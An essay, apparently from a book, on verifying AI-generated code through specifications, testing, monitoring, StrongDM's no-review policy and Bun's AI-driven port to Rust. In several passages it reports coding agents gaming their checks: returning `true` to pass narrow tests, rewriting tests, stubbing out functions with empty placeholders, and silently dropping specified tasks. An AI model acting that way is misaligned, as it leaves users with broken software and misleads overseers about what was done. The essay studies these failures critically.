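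Defenders can also say that agents are at an earlier stage. The Mechanical Orchard post says that early compilers produced slow, unreadable code full of unused parts, and that their advocates told people not to mind, much as advocates of AI code do now. It credits an engineer named Kate Spinney with a test for when to stop reading the code. She would be happy not to look at an AI's code once she had spent five hours reading a lot of its earlier code without wanting to remove or greatly change any of it. When the post appeared, its author still read every line but expected agents to meet that standard.

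Spinney's test is a sensible way to build a track record, but the assurance it gives is limited. If she reads 100 randomly chosen changes and finds no serious fault, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such changes contain one. A team that merges 1,000 changes a month could still be merging nearly thirty with serious faults. The figure also holds only if she notices every fault, which no reviewer managed in Edmundson's experiment, and it applies to future changes only if they resemble the ones she read. A compiler has a version number and its users can put off an upgrade, but the Mechanical Orchard post describes the models behind coding agents as services that keep changing without a changelog. Spinney may therefore have to repeat her five-hour test without knowing when.

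## Reviewing a specification instead of the code

Some teams try to settle what an instruction leaves open before a coding agent writes any code. They call this specification-first, or spec-driven, development. Suppose the manager of the online shop asks for a page that accepts returns within thirty days. The engineer first has an agent expand her request into a specification:

> 1. A customer may return an order up to and including the thirtieth day after delivery.
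> 2. The day of delivery is day zero, and each day ends at midnight in the customer's time zone.
> 3. When the site refuses a return, it shows the last day on which it would have accepted one.

The manager and the engineer read these lines, correct them and approve them. The agent then writes the code, and the team checks it against the specification. They can run tests based on each line, ask another AI system to compare the two, or attempt a proof if someone has translated the lines into a formal language. When the code and the specification don't match, *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) advises teams to fix the code if the specification is valid and otherwise to revise the specification, which remains the authority either way.

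Someone has to choose between counting midnights and counting 24-hour periods. Line 2 shows the manager that choice in a sentence she understands, before the agent builds anything on it.

The person who approves a specification often didn't write it. In GitHub Spec Kit, a tool for this way of working, the agent drafts the specification from a short description and the developer reviews it, according to *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites BMW research in which practitioners reported that AI drafting often saved a full developer-day per feature. The paper concludes that people's effort is moving from expressing what they want to checking that a draft expresses it accurately. The procedure therefore depends on how well people check the draft.

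In practice, teams follow the procedure loosely. In the student projects, 14% of the specifications arrived in the same commit (saved batch of changes) as the code they described, and students edited only 12% after starting on the implementation. In one project, 13 of the 17 specifications were eight-word placeholders. Professionals may be more disciplined, but they too seem to stop checking once a change is finished. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, who said they compared code with specifications mainly when they completed a change, not over time. If later changes alter only the code, the specification no longer describes the system accurately.

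### The case for reading the specification

A specification can be much shorter than the code. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, had a language model write a 926-word specification for a small coding agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned it into a working Python program without manual edits. Monperrus then gave the same specification to the new program, which wrote a second program that also met it. He concludes that the implementation is disposable and that reviewers should audit the specification, which one engineer can read in under five minutes. Correcting an error in the specification keeps it out of every program generated from it.

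The experiment shows that a recent model can build a working program from a short specification. It is weaker evidence that the specification contained everything that mattered, because Monperrus checked both programs by hand against that same specification. His check could not reveal a fault in anything it left out.

Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, tried something similar on ordinary work at Meta. They took 72 code changes that developers had made by conversing with an AI assistant. For each change, a model read the conversation and the finished code and wrote a specification. A second agent, which saw neither, then tried to rebuild the change from the specification and the rest of the company's code. Paltenghi and Chandra scored the result out of six:

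$$\text{score} = 3t + 2v + a$$

Here *t* is the share of tests that the rebuilt code passed, and *v* is the share of behavioural conditions that it met. A model had extracted these conditions without using the specification. *a* is 1 if another model judged that the rebuilt code fitted the original intent, and 0 if not.

The average score was 5.06, compared with 4.23 when the agent worked from the summaries developers wrote for code review. In one case, a developer had rewritten a tool that deletes leftover records when a customer account closes. His summary explained the new design clearly, but omitted that the tool must count failed reads separately from failed deletions and may skip an account only if both of its lists of record groups are empty. The agent that worked from the summary counted the two kinds of failure together and skipped accounts when either list was empty. The agent that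 worked from the longer specification got both right.

These specifications averaged about 7,000 characters, against 42,000 for the changes, so a reviewer would have about a sixth as much to read. But only 54.4% of the rebuilt changes passed all three checks, and the checks were lenient. When the researchers had a model delete about half the pieces of each original change, the check on behavioural conditions still passed 47% of the damaged versions. The average score rose to 5.74 after a model revised the weaker specifications up to three times, but Paltenghi and Chandra kept the best attempt for each task, so some of that gain is probably luck.

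A successful rebuild also doesn't show that the original change was right. The specification came partly from the finished code, so it could contain a mistake made by the developer and the assistant, which the second agent could then reproduce. Someone would have to notice the mistake while reading the specification, and Paltenghi and Chandra leave the study of human reviewers to future work.

### How much a specification has to contain

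*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example of a simple request that is ambiguous. Someone asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the function could keep one copy of each number and return [1, 2, 3, 4], or drop every number that appears more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. A colleague would ask which was wanted or know from the context. A language model typically writes the first version, which looks correct to anyone who doesn't have the second in mind.

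Lahiri, of Microsoft Research, calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. He wants AI systems to help close it by translating people's wishes into statements that a machine can check. These range from single examples of input and output, through assertions that run with the program, to full formal specifications that support a proof. He points out that the specifications in tools such as Spec Kit remain informal, so a machine cannot verify the code against them directly. Checkable statements can find faults, as when model-written assertions caught one in eight of a collection of real bugs from large Java projects.

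The computer scientist Ben Livshits doubts that reviewing a specification can fully replace reviewing the code. In Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum*, he describes a "specification inversion", in which a complete formal specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the program. Complete specifications would then move the need for precision to another document without reducing it. Livshits adds that programmers who write code by hand work out a specification in their heads as they go. The shop's engineer might never have thought about late-night deliveries until he had to write the line that counts days. If he has to foresee every such case, he loses that prompt. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) makes a similar objection to people who claim to generate programs purely from specification documents.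 It says they are wrong to believe that such documents are simpler than the code.

Brooker (2025) answers that people have always specified almost all programs in natural language, by talking to customers and product managers, and that these specifications are usually fuzzy and incomplete. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks natural language can't produce useful software. But the fuzziness was tolerable partly because programmers found the open questions as they worked and could ask about them, whereas an agent may settle them without telling anyone.

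Much of this disagreement is about how complete a specification has to be. Livshits describes the document needed to prove total correctness, while Monperrus wants one short enough to read in 15 minutes and leaves the rest to the agent. Paltenghi and Chandra tested specifications between these extremes. Specifications of about 2,100 characters led to an average score of 4.81, and their standard ones to 5.06. Versions of nearly 12,000 characters reached 5.55, but these copied 63% of the distinctive names and values in the original code, so a reviewer who reads one is already reading a good part of the code. The researchers think that much of the extra success came from the copying.

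Monperrus recommends treating any behaviour that the specification doesn't describe as intentionally undefined. This is reasonable if nobody cares which way the program behaves. But the shop's page will either accept or refuse a parcel that came at eleven at night, and the customer will care which, even if the specification doesn't cover it. Monperrus also suggests looking for such gaps by checking whether the specification describes each error condition and each call to an outside service in the generated code. That is sensible, but a person or a tool has to read the code to do it.

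His other suggestion is to give the specification to two engineers or two independent models and see whether their programs behave alike. If they don't, the specification is ambiguous, but if they do, the team learns less, because both may have filled the same gap in the same wrong way. Paltenghi and Chandra found signs of this when they rebuilt each change three times. Pairs of failed rebuilds were almost as similar as pairs of successful ones, averaging 0.86 and 0.89 on a scale where identical text scores 1. They concluded that vague specifications push separate agents towards the same incorrect solution. All their agents used the same model, so different models might diverge more.

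### Whether people notice a wrong specification

Formal statements remove some of the ambiguity, but people then have to judge whether the formal statement is the one they meant. A *postcondition* is a checkable statement that must hold of a function's result when the function finishes. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, describe a developer who needs a function called `has_close_elements`. It takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and should return True if any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. A language model proposes a postcondition equivalent to this one, in which `ret` is the function's answer:

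```python
assert not ret or any(
    x != y and abs(x - y) < threshold
    for x in numbers for y in numbers)
```

In words, either the answer is False or the list contains two different numbers closer together than the threshold. This condition has two faults, although it sounds right.

For the list [2.0, 2.0] and a threshold of 0.5, the correct answer is True because the two numbers are zero apart. The first half of the assertion fails because `ret` is True. The second half searches for a close pair, but the condition `x != y` compares the numbers, not their positions in the list. Since the two numbers are equal, the search skips them and finds nothing, so the assertion rejects the correct answer.

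The second fault is that the answer False satisfies the first half on its own, whatever the list contains, so a function consisting only of `return False` would pass on every input.

Lahiri has names for these two ways of going wrong. A specification is *sound* if it doesn't reject correct behaviour and *complete* to the extent that it rejects incorrect behaviour. Both can be estimated from examples, before anyone has written the function. For soundness, a tool checks that the specification accepts each correct output. For completeness, it alters each output and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects. Three examples with a threshold of 0.5 are enough to expose this postcondition:

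| List | Correct answer | Given the correct answer, the assertion | Given the opposite answer, the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1.0, 1.2] | True | accepts it | accepts it |
| [1.0, 2.0] | False | accepts it | rejects it |
| [2.0, 2.0] | True | rejects it | accepts it |

It accepts two of the three correct answers and rejects only one of the three wrong ones. On the last list, it rejects the correct answer and accepts the wrong one.

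Kaufman and colleagues tested whether 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, would notice such faults. They used 26 short functions, each with one correct and one incorrect postcondition written by a language model. Each incorrect postcondition rejected at least one correct result, like the assertion above with [2.0, 2.0]. Participants saw a function's description, its code and one of the postconditions, and judged whether the postcondition was right, assuming the code was correct. Each participant received ten problems. Some problems included an English explanation of the postcondition, which could be exact, too strict, too loose or wrong.

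Participants recognised 74% of the correct postconditions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was roughly 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both kinds, and was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong. Programming experience made no detectable difference. For `has_close_elements`, 77% recognised the correct postcondition and 18% spotted the incorrect one. For a function that matches parentheses, however, most people caught the incorrect version, and most also rejected the correct one.

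Participants accepted 74% of correct postconditions and 51% of incorrect ones. If four out of five postconditions a model writes are correct, approval by reviewers like these raises the chance that a given one is correct from 80% to about 85%. About 15% of approved postconditions would still be incorrect, so a team would be wrong to treat approval as proof.

Kaufman and colleagues had predicted that the English explanations would help, but participants judged no more accurately with an explanation than without one, even when it was exact. Explanations that left out one of the postcondition's requirements were worse than exact ones, yet they raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no explanation. A reviewer who asks an agent to put a formal specification into plain words may therefore become more confident in it without judging it any more accurately.

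In a follow-up, ten other developers talked through their reasoning on five functions. They did best when they could match each part of the description to a part of the postcondition. For example, one noticed that an assertion had no check for whole numbers. That method works less well on `x != y`, which looks like a correct way to avoid comparing a number with itself. To find the fault, a reader has to think of a list with a repeated number. In the main experiment, people who correctly rejected a bad postcondition spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who wrongly accepted one spent 97.

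The experiment has limits. The functions were short, self-contained exercises, and the postconditions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are old models. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones may be harder to see. The experiment used only functions for which the models had produced both a correct and an incorrect postcondition, and it showed the two kinds equally often, so the results don't measure how often models go wrong. Participants also read logical expressions, whereas most teams approve specifications in ordinary language, which may be easier to judge or may just feel easier. The task was easier than a real review in one respect, because participants could compare the postcondition with working code, which doesn't yet exist in a specification-first project.

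Favourable ratings of a specification don't show that reviewers would notice an error in it. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated formal specifications written by an AI system about as highly as the reference specifications, both for helping them understand a program and for capturing what it was meant to do. The students were not asked to find planted errors. Experts can also miss flaws that an automatic check finds. Lahiri describes a model-written specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required only that every element of the result appear in both lists and that none repeat, so a function that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

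It is easy to write a specification that a wrong answer can satisfy. Livshits illustrates precise specification with a test that a sorting function's output must be in ascending order, but an empty list also passes that test. The requirement is true of the correct answer, so a reader who is picturing that answer sees nothing wrong.

People seem to do better with concrete cases. Lahiri reports a study of TiCoder, a tool that has a model write several versions of a function and then looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. It shows the user one such input with a possible output, and the user judges whether that output is right. For the shared-elements function, it might show [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] with the output [2, 2]. A user who rejects that output has ruled out repeats without writing any logic. In a trial with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged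 correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The trial was small and the task differed from Kaufman's, so the percentages aren't comparable. TiCoder also shows only inputs on which the versions disagree, so it doesn't prompt users to check a wrong assumption that all the versions share.

More examples also help to check formal specifications. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) tested how well language models turn program descriptions into formal conditions. Adding automatically generated tests to the hand-prepared ones exposed wrong conditions that the hand-prepared tests had missed.

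### A banking service whose code nobody read

Farchi (2026), in *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, followed a specification-first method through a whole small project. Farchi, a researcher at IBM, specified money transfers for an online bank in English with some mathematical notation. Each account belongs to one user and has a balance. A transfer takes an amount from one account and adds it to another if the first has enough money, and otherwise does nothing. ChatGPT reviewed the specification and generated a simulation of 106 lines of Python. Farchi never read the code line by line. He relied on the simulation's logs and on a property that should hold after every transfer:

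$$\sum_{a} B'(a) = \sum_{a} B(a)$$

B(a) is the balance of account a before the transfer and B′(a) is the balance after it, so the equation means transfers neither create nor destroy money. ChatGPT wrote a short proof, which Farchi reviewed, and the simulation checked the equation as it ran. When Farchi added scheduled and recurring transfers, the program grew to 265 lines, but the equation and its proof still applied, and the check passed in every run.

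Trying to prove the property helped Farchi improve the specification. He learned from ChatGPT that his first version added up the accounts when it should have added up their balances, and that it didn't specify whether a balance could go negative. He got these benefits without reading any code.

Farchi also found omissions. When he asked ChatGPT to rewrite the specification in Z, a formal notation, the result named the user making each transfer but didn't require that user to own the account, so one customer could spend another's money. The proof didn't reveal this, because the total stays the same whoever owns the accounts. Farchi caught the omission by comparing the new version with his original, which contained the requirement.

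Both versions also seem to lack a condition that the two accounts be different, although the proof treats them as separate. If a program reads both balances before it changes either, a customer with £100 who transfers £30 to the same account could end up with £130. Farchi's running check would catch this if such a transfer came up in the simulation. The check never failed, so his program presumably handled the case, but a reader can't tell from the specification what the program does with such a transfer.

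Once specifications grew beyond a few pages, the AI sometimes silently dropped tasks or whole sections. Someone who approves a long specification without looking at the code may therefore not notice that the agent never acted on one of its requirements. The check on the total wouldn't reveal the omission, because a missing feature moves no money. This is one author's observation, and he doesn't report how many times it happened. He wrote the specification and judged the results himself, and he doesn't know which version of the model he used. He acknowledges that his proofs cover the specification and don't show that the code follows it.

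### Comparing a specification with existing code

If a program already exists, a team can look for gaps in its specification by checking whether the specification answers questions about what the code does. *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) describes a way to do this, developed at Amazon Web Services for companies that want to replace old software without losing its business rules. A language model reads the code and writes questions about its behaviour, each with a reference answer. A second model call tries to answer each question from the specification alone, and a third compares the two answers. For example, the code may give a 15% discount on an order of exactly 1,000. If the specification gives 20%, it contradicts the code. If it contains no answer, it has a gap. *Fidelity* is the share of questions on which the answers agree.

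They tested the method on 15 programs from a public credit-card application, with 911 questions that they kept back from the model revising the specifications:

| Result | Before revision | After seven revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers agree | 535 (59%) | 806 (88%) |
| Specification contradicts the code | 120 | 46 |
| Specification has a gap | 256 | 59 |

The initial specifications left out the answer roughly twice as often as they gave a wrong one. Revision fixed most problems of both kinds but also introduced new ones. In the final round, 21 answers improved and 21 got worse. An expert who checked 30 of the edits found that five had added incorrect claims. The same expert confirmed 119 of 120 reference answers, so the questions were a fairly reliable guide to the code. However, the expert disagreed with 27 of the 120 verdicts on the initial specifications.

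Shortening a specification can undo much of this. On a large private system, a further step that made the document more abstract reduced its fidelity from 0.86 to 0.43, mainly because the new version omitted behaviour that the earlier one had described. Whether this matters depends on the document's purpose. Three specialists examined a sample of 24 questions and considered a third of them technical noise. An official manual may also leave out details that its readers don't need.

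For the shop, a question about a parcel that arrives at eleven at night would show whether the specification covers late deliveries. If it doesn't, the engineer can take the question to the manager without either of them reading the code. But fidelity measures agreement with the code, and the code may be wrong. If an agent had counted midnights when the shop wanted 24-hour periods, a specification that accurately described the agent's method would score perfectly on that question. Erata and colleagues also warn that high fidelity doesn't prove that two systems behave alike, since the questions may miss behaviour that depends on several files.

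### What approval establishes

When the manager approves the three lines about returns, the team knows that someone with authority over the policy saw the choices in them and accepted them. Testers can then check the system against those lines. If a customer complains about a refusal, the engineer can tell whether the code broke the policy or followed a policy that the manager now regrets. The team can rely on approval only for statements the manager understood, so approval of "each day ends at midnight" is more useful than approval of an expression full of `x` and `y`.

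The three lines don't limit who may ask for a return or where the refund goes. The manager assumes that only the buyer can return an order and that the money goes back to the card that paid for it. She checks each line of the specification against what she wants and finds it correct, so she doesn't notice that these limits are missing. If the agent builds a page that refunds anyone who types in a valid order number, tests based on the three lines will pass, and a proof that the code meets them would also succeed.

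Agents satisfy many requirements that nobody wrote down. Paltenghi and Chandra found that an agent could often work out naming conventions and module structure from the surrounding code, and an agent building a returns page might well ask customers to log in because most shops do. Leaving a requirement unstated is more dangerous when the owners want something unusual or the existing code is misleading. The people best placed to notice that a requirement is missing are often so used to it that they no longer think of it as a rule.

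Rereading the specification is a poor way to find what it omits. Farchi found the missing ownership check by comparing the new document with an earlier one. TiCoder relies on several versions of the code, and Erata and colleagues derive their questions from an existing program. A team that has only the approved specification can still run the finished system on cases that nobody wrote down and ask the owners whether they like the results.

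## Testing a system and watching what it does

To judge a program by its behaviour, a team needs inputs and an *oracle*, the testers' term for a way to tell whether each result is right. In the shop's test for the thirtieth day, the input is an order delivered thirty days ago, and the oracle is the engineer's statement that the site should accept the return. The usual ways of producing behavioural evidence differ mainly in where the inputs and the oracle come from.

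| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example test | One chosen input and the expected result | The actual result | The two results differ |
| Property-based test | Many generated inputs and a general rule | A pass, or an input that breaks the rule | Any input breaks the rule |
| Comparison with a reference implementation | The same inputs, given to two programs | Two sets of results | The results differ |
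| Mutation testing | A copy of the code with a small deliberate fault, and the existing tests | The test results for the faulty copy | Every test still passes |
| Staged release | A small share of real requests | Errors and timings for the old and new versions | The new version does worse |
| Production monitoring | All real requests | Logs, timings, complaints | A measure crosses a limit that the team has set |

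An example test is exact, but it covers one case that somebody thought of. If a coding agent writes both the code and the tests, it may take the expected result from its own code, and then the test will pass even if the code is wrong.

In property-based testing, the engineer gives a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds of inputs to try to break it. One rule for the shop is that if the site accepts a return on one day, it would also have accepted it the day before:

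```python
@given(orders(), integers(0, 60))
def test_a_day_earlier_is_never_worse(order, day):
    if accepts(order, day + 1):
        assert accepts(order, day)
```

The tool may well try a parcel that arrived at 11 p.m., which the engineer might not have done. But a rule is usually a weaker check than an exact answer. The shop's original bug, which rejected returns on the thirtieth day, doesn't break this rule, and neither does a site that rejects every return.

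A reference implementation, meaning another program that does the same job, gives an exact answer for every input. Csmith found its compiler bugs this way. If the shop replaced its old returns system, it could run last year's returns through both systems and look at every case where the results differed. Someone would still have to decide which system was wrong, and a fault common to both would not show up.

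Mutation testing checks a program's tests by making small changes to the code and seeing whether any test fails. Suppose the shop tests only orders from ten and forty days ago. A tool changes `<=` back to `<` and both tests still pass, so the team learns that it has no test for day thirty. Even after someone adds one, a change that extends the window to thirty-one days will go undetected until someone tests day thirty-one. An engineer has to review each undetected change, because some don't affect behaviour and need no test. The tool can only alter existing code, so it won't reveal a missing check, such as whether the person asking for the refund bought the goods.

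In a staged release, often called a canary release, the team sends perhaps 1% of real requests to the new version and compares its record with the old version's. Customers supply inputs that no tester would have imagined, but the team usually has only a crude way to check whether the results are right. Monitoring tools can count crashes, error messages and slow pages. If the site wrongly refuses a return, it still shows a normal page at normal speed, so the team will miss the mistake unless it also tracks the share of returns refused or a customer complains.

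### What a clean record establishes

Let *p* be the probability that the program fails on a request drawn at random from real use. If *n* requests are independent, the probability that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on *p*, a tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

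The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the failure rate were higher than this upper limit, more than 95% of such trials would have shown at least one failure. The 3% figure for Kate Spinney's reading test comes from the same calculation.

With 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000, so a site that handles a million requests a day could still fail up to 300 times a day. In a staged release that sends 1% of that traffic to a new version, one clean day covers 10,000 requests and gives the same bound. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean runs. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the clean runs can't show that. If a single run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

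The calculation is valid only if the runs resemble real use, and tests that engineers or agents make up usually don't. Even a sample of real requests goes out of date, because customers' returns in January differ from those in June.

Runs are not independent if they repeat the same inputs. If the program always handles the same order the same way, running 100 orders 100 times each provides only as much evidence as 100 runs, so the bound is 3%, not 0.03%. The program also has to stay the same. Strictly, the count goes back to zero whenever someone changes the code, although a team may reasonably give the earlier runs some weight if the new version differs by one line. Someone also has to notice every failure, because if monitoring detects only half of them, the bound doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

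Even when all these assumptions hold, the bound applies only to the average request. If 1% of parcels arrive late at night, 10,000 runs will include about 100 of them, so the site could mishandle up to 3% of late-night returns. The bound also counts a misspelt message and a refund to a thief as one failure each. It doesn't cover a thief who tries order numbers until one works, because such a thief is not a random draw from last month's customers.

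### Why testing can't support extreme claims

An online shop can afford three million runs and can probably survive a few wrongful refusals. Aircraft controls need far stronger assurance. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that statistical testing can't provide it. They worked at NASA's Langley Research Center and considered a system that may have at most one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that only just meets this requirement fails once in ten billion hours on average. Butler and Finelli calculate how long testers would expect to wait for the first failure:

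| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies. Reaching 95% confidence by the 3/*n* rule would require testing for about three times as long without a failure.

Fixing faults as testing finds them can take too long to make a program meet the requirement. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project how a program would improve with each fix. Its chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes. But each remaining fault is rarer and so takes longer to find, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second. The projection also assumes that a trend seen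 over six fixes holds for 17 more.

Another approach is for separate teams to write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can assume independence, because programming errors come from human reasoning. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. When versions are very reliable, joint failures are too rare for testers to measure how often they happen.

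Butler and Finelli's argument shows that testers can't establish extreme reliability by watching software from outside, though the software may still be that reliable. The argument also depends on how fast inputs arrive. By their figures, if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the same requirement would take about 1.3 years to test. They set this case aside because their subject was real-time control, but many business systems are closer to this case than to an aircraft. The shop can replay years of returns overnight, so it is more likely to run short of realistic orders and trustworthy answers than of time. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims of reliability. Stronger claims need other evidence, such as a proof or an examination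 of how the program works.

### A team that forbids human review

As a matter of policy, StrongDM's AI team relies on how its software behaves. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) lays down the rules that people must not write code and must not review it. McCarthy, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025.

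The team's agents made little progress until the team added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. McCarthy's example is `return true`, which passes a narrow test without doing the work. An agent can also rewrite a test stored in the same codebase. The team therefore switched to *scenarios*, which describe a user trying to complete a task from start to finish. It often stores these outside the codebase. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the data that machine-learning researchers leave out of training so they can test a model on new cases.

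A scenario might have a new employee ask for access to a finance spreadsheet and a manager approve it. Simulated users act out the scenario, and a language model judges whether the run would probably satisfy the real user. *Satisfaction* is the share of observed runs, across all scenarios, that pass this judgement. McCarthy prefers this measure to a simple pass or fail because much of the team's software contains AI agents, so two runs of the same scenario can go differently.

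The team built working copies of the outside services that its software depends on, including Slack, Jira, Google Drive and Okta (a login service). McCarthy calls the collection the Digital Twin Universe. He reports that the team can use it to run thousands of scenarios an hour without hitting usage limits, and to test failures that would be dangerous to cause on the live services.

In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, describes visiting the team in October 2025 and seeing the copied services and a swarm of simulated testers at work. He likens the hidden scenarios to an outside quality-assurance team, which is expensive but highly effective. He was surprised that the team was building software to manage user permissions, because he expected security software to be the last thing anyone would build from unreviewed AI code.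 He also doubts the economics, because McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on AI use per engineer has room for improvement. Willison calculates that this is about $20,000 a month, which would make the method far less interesting to him.

Neither of them gives a satisfaction score, the number of scenarios or the number of faults customers encountered. Their accounts are good evidence that three people can build working software this way, but they don't show how often it fails. Outsiders can at least inspect one of the products, because the team has published about 32,000 lines of code for storing agents' conversation histories.

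A satisfaction score of 0.99 doesn't show how serious the failures were. Ten runs in a thousand could have been clumsy, or ten could have given a stranger access to the payroll. The 3/*n* bound applies only if the scenarios match real use, and running the same ones thousands of times adds little new evidence. A holdout set also becomes less reliable if agents keep revising the code until the scenarios pass, because they gradually fit the code to those scenarios even if they never see the text. The team could counter this by adding new scenarios and keeping some for a final check, but McCarthy doesn't say whether it does.

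The copied services raise a similar problem. As Willison understood it, agents built them mainly from each service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, a team member, later explained that they aimed for full compatibility with the popular libraries that other programs use to connect to these services. That is a sensible outside check, but it won't reveal undocumented behaviour that the libraries don't use. The judge is a language model too, so it may miss the same errors as the agents that wrote the code.

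StrongDM's method looks most convincing for failures that a user would notice and someone could undo, such as a stuck request. It is weaker for permissions granted by mistake, because the person who receives them may be satisfied.

### Moving Bun from Zig to Rust

Unlike StrongDM's team, Bun's makers already had a working program that did what they wanted. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs packages and bundles code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and their mistakes kept causing crashes and leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of these mistakes.

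*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and he used one of its unreleased models, so he has an interest in the project's success.

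Sumner asked for a close translation into Rust with as few changes in behaviour as possible. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux, more than 60,000 tests made about 1.39 million checks. In the first full runs, 972 test files had failures, and two days later 23 files still had failures. Sumner merged the code when every test passed on all six platforms. He also confirmed that the tests were running, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

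The precaution made sense because at an earlier stage, when Sumner told the agents to make the code compile, some of them replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. But a failing test didn't always mean the new program was worse. One test required Bun to report an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version used less memory for each level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

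As well as checking the program's behaviour, Sumner had AI reviewers look for faults in every change. He also read the translation guide himself and compared a lot of the Rust code with the Zig code side by side. The translation was so close that engineers who understood the old program could find their way around the new one, so the team kept what Naur called a theory of the program.

Merging the code did not release it to everyone, but volunteers could try it in a canary version, and Claude Code switched to it on 17 June. Sumner writes that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) looked inside Claude Code, found the names of 563 Rust source files and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, compared the two versions with a script that had exposed a memory leak. The old version's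 memory use passed 900 MiB at around the 96th repetition, while the new version's peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 repetitions.

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), and the team had fixed them all. One came from a difference between two similar-looking instructions, Zig's `assert` and Rust's `debug_assert!`. Zig's `assert` runs the code inside it in every build, while `debug_assert!` runs it only in debug builds, which developers use while working. The compiler leaves that code out of the version customers get. One `debug_assert!` contained a step that the development server needed to reload edited pages, so reloading worked in debug builds but broke in certain cases in the released version. Testing only the debug build would not have revealed the fault.

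In another case, the translation kept a temporary value of 64 where the original had used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The lower limit also exposed a counting error that the translation had copied from the Zig code. On Mac and Linux, the Zig version had no check to stop it writing past the end of its storage, whereas the Rust version stopped with an error. A close port can contain the same faults as the original, and tests that compare the two won't reveal them.

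The tests also missed some memory faults. In May, *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) summarised a public report that a function in the new code could leave references to memory that was no longer valid, even when the calling code used only Rust's supposedly safe features. A tool called Miri can detect such faults, but only in the executions that someone runs, according to Rust's documentation. Bun's team has since started using Miri on a growing part of the code. It also continuously feeds generated inputs to the parts of Bun that read files, and 100 billion runs have led to about 15 proposed fixes. The 3/*n* bound doesn't apply to those runs, because they found faults and the inputs weren't a sample of what users write.

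In *Bun 1.4* (2026), jarred, ciro and colleagues announced the first full release in Rust on 20 August. The next version, 1.4.1, fixed 202 issues, 15 of which Bun's release notes list as regressions in 1.4.0. Some were serious for anyone affected. Web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could time out early, and a download could be cut short if the server closed the connection while the user's program was still uploading.

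It is hard to say how many of the 15 regressions came from the port, because the release notes don't give a cause for each one. According to Bun, version 1.4 also included many new features and more than 2,900 fixes, any of which could have broken something. Version 1.4.1 then introduced more regressions. Bun's notes for 1.4.2 describe one that could give two variables the same name when Bun bundled a program. Some bundles failed to load, and others could run but compute wrong values. This fault appeared months after the translation, despite the same huge collection of tests.

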